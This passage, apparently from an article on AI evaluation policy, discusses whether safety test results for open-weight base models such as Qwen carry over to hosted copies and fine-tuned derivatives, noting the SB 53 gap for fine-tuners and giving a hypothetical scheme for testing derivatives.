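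Testing an open-weight model can be very efficient because the results may apply to thousands of copies and derivatives. Most new derivatives are built on Qwen models, so a serious fault in a Qwen base model could be worth finding even if few people used that model directly.

The results carry over best to unaltered copies, but even those can behave differently from one host to another. A Security had to run DeepSeek's model on a single host after requests in earlier runs often fell back to an alternative. A host may also compress a model to save money, or add its own instructions and filters.

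Derivatives are less predictable. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a company can train a narrow medical model that fails in ways its parent never would. A clean result for the parent would then give false reassurance. The laws don't help much either. SB 53 covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, so a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model appears to be exempt.

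Evaluators could check whether a base model's test results also apply to its derivatives by testing the base model and then its most used derivatives. Suppose the base model gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of test questions and five popular derivatives do so in 1% to 3%. Testing the base model would be a reasonable guide to similar derivatives. If one derivative gave dangerous advice in 15% of test questions, evaluators would need to test derivatives of that kind separately, starting with those that hospitals and other high-stakes users rely on.
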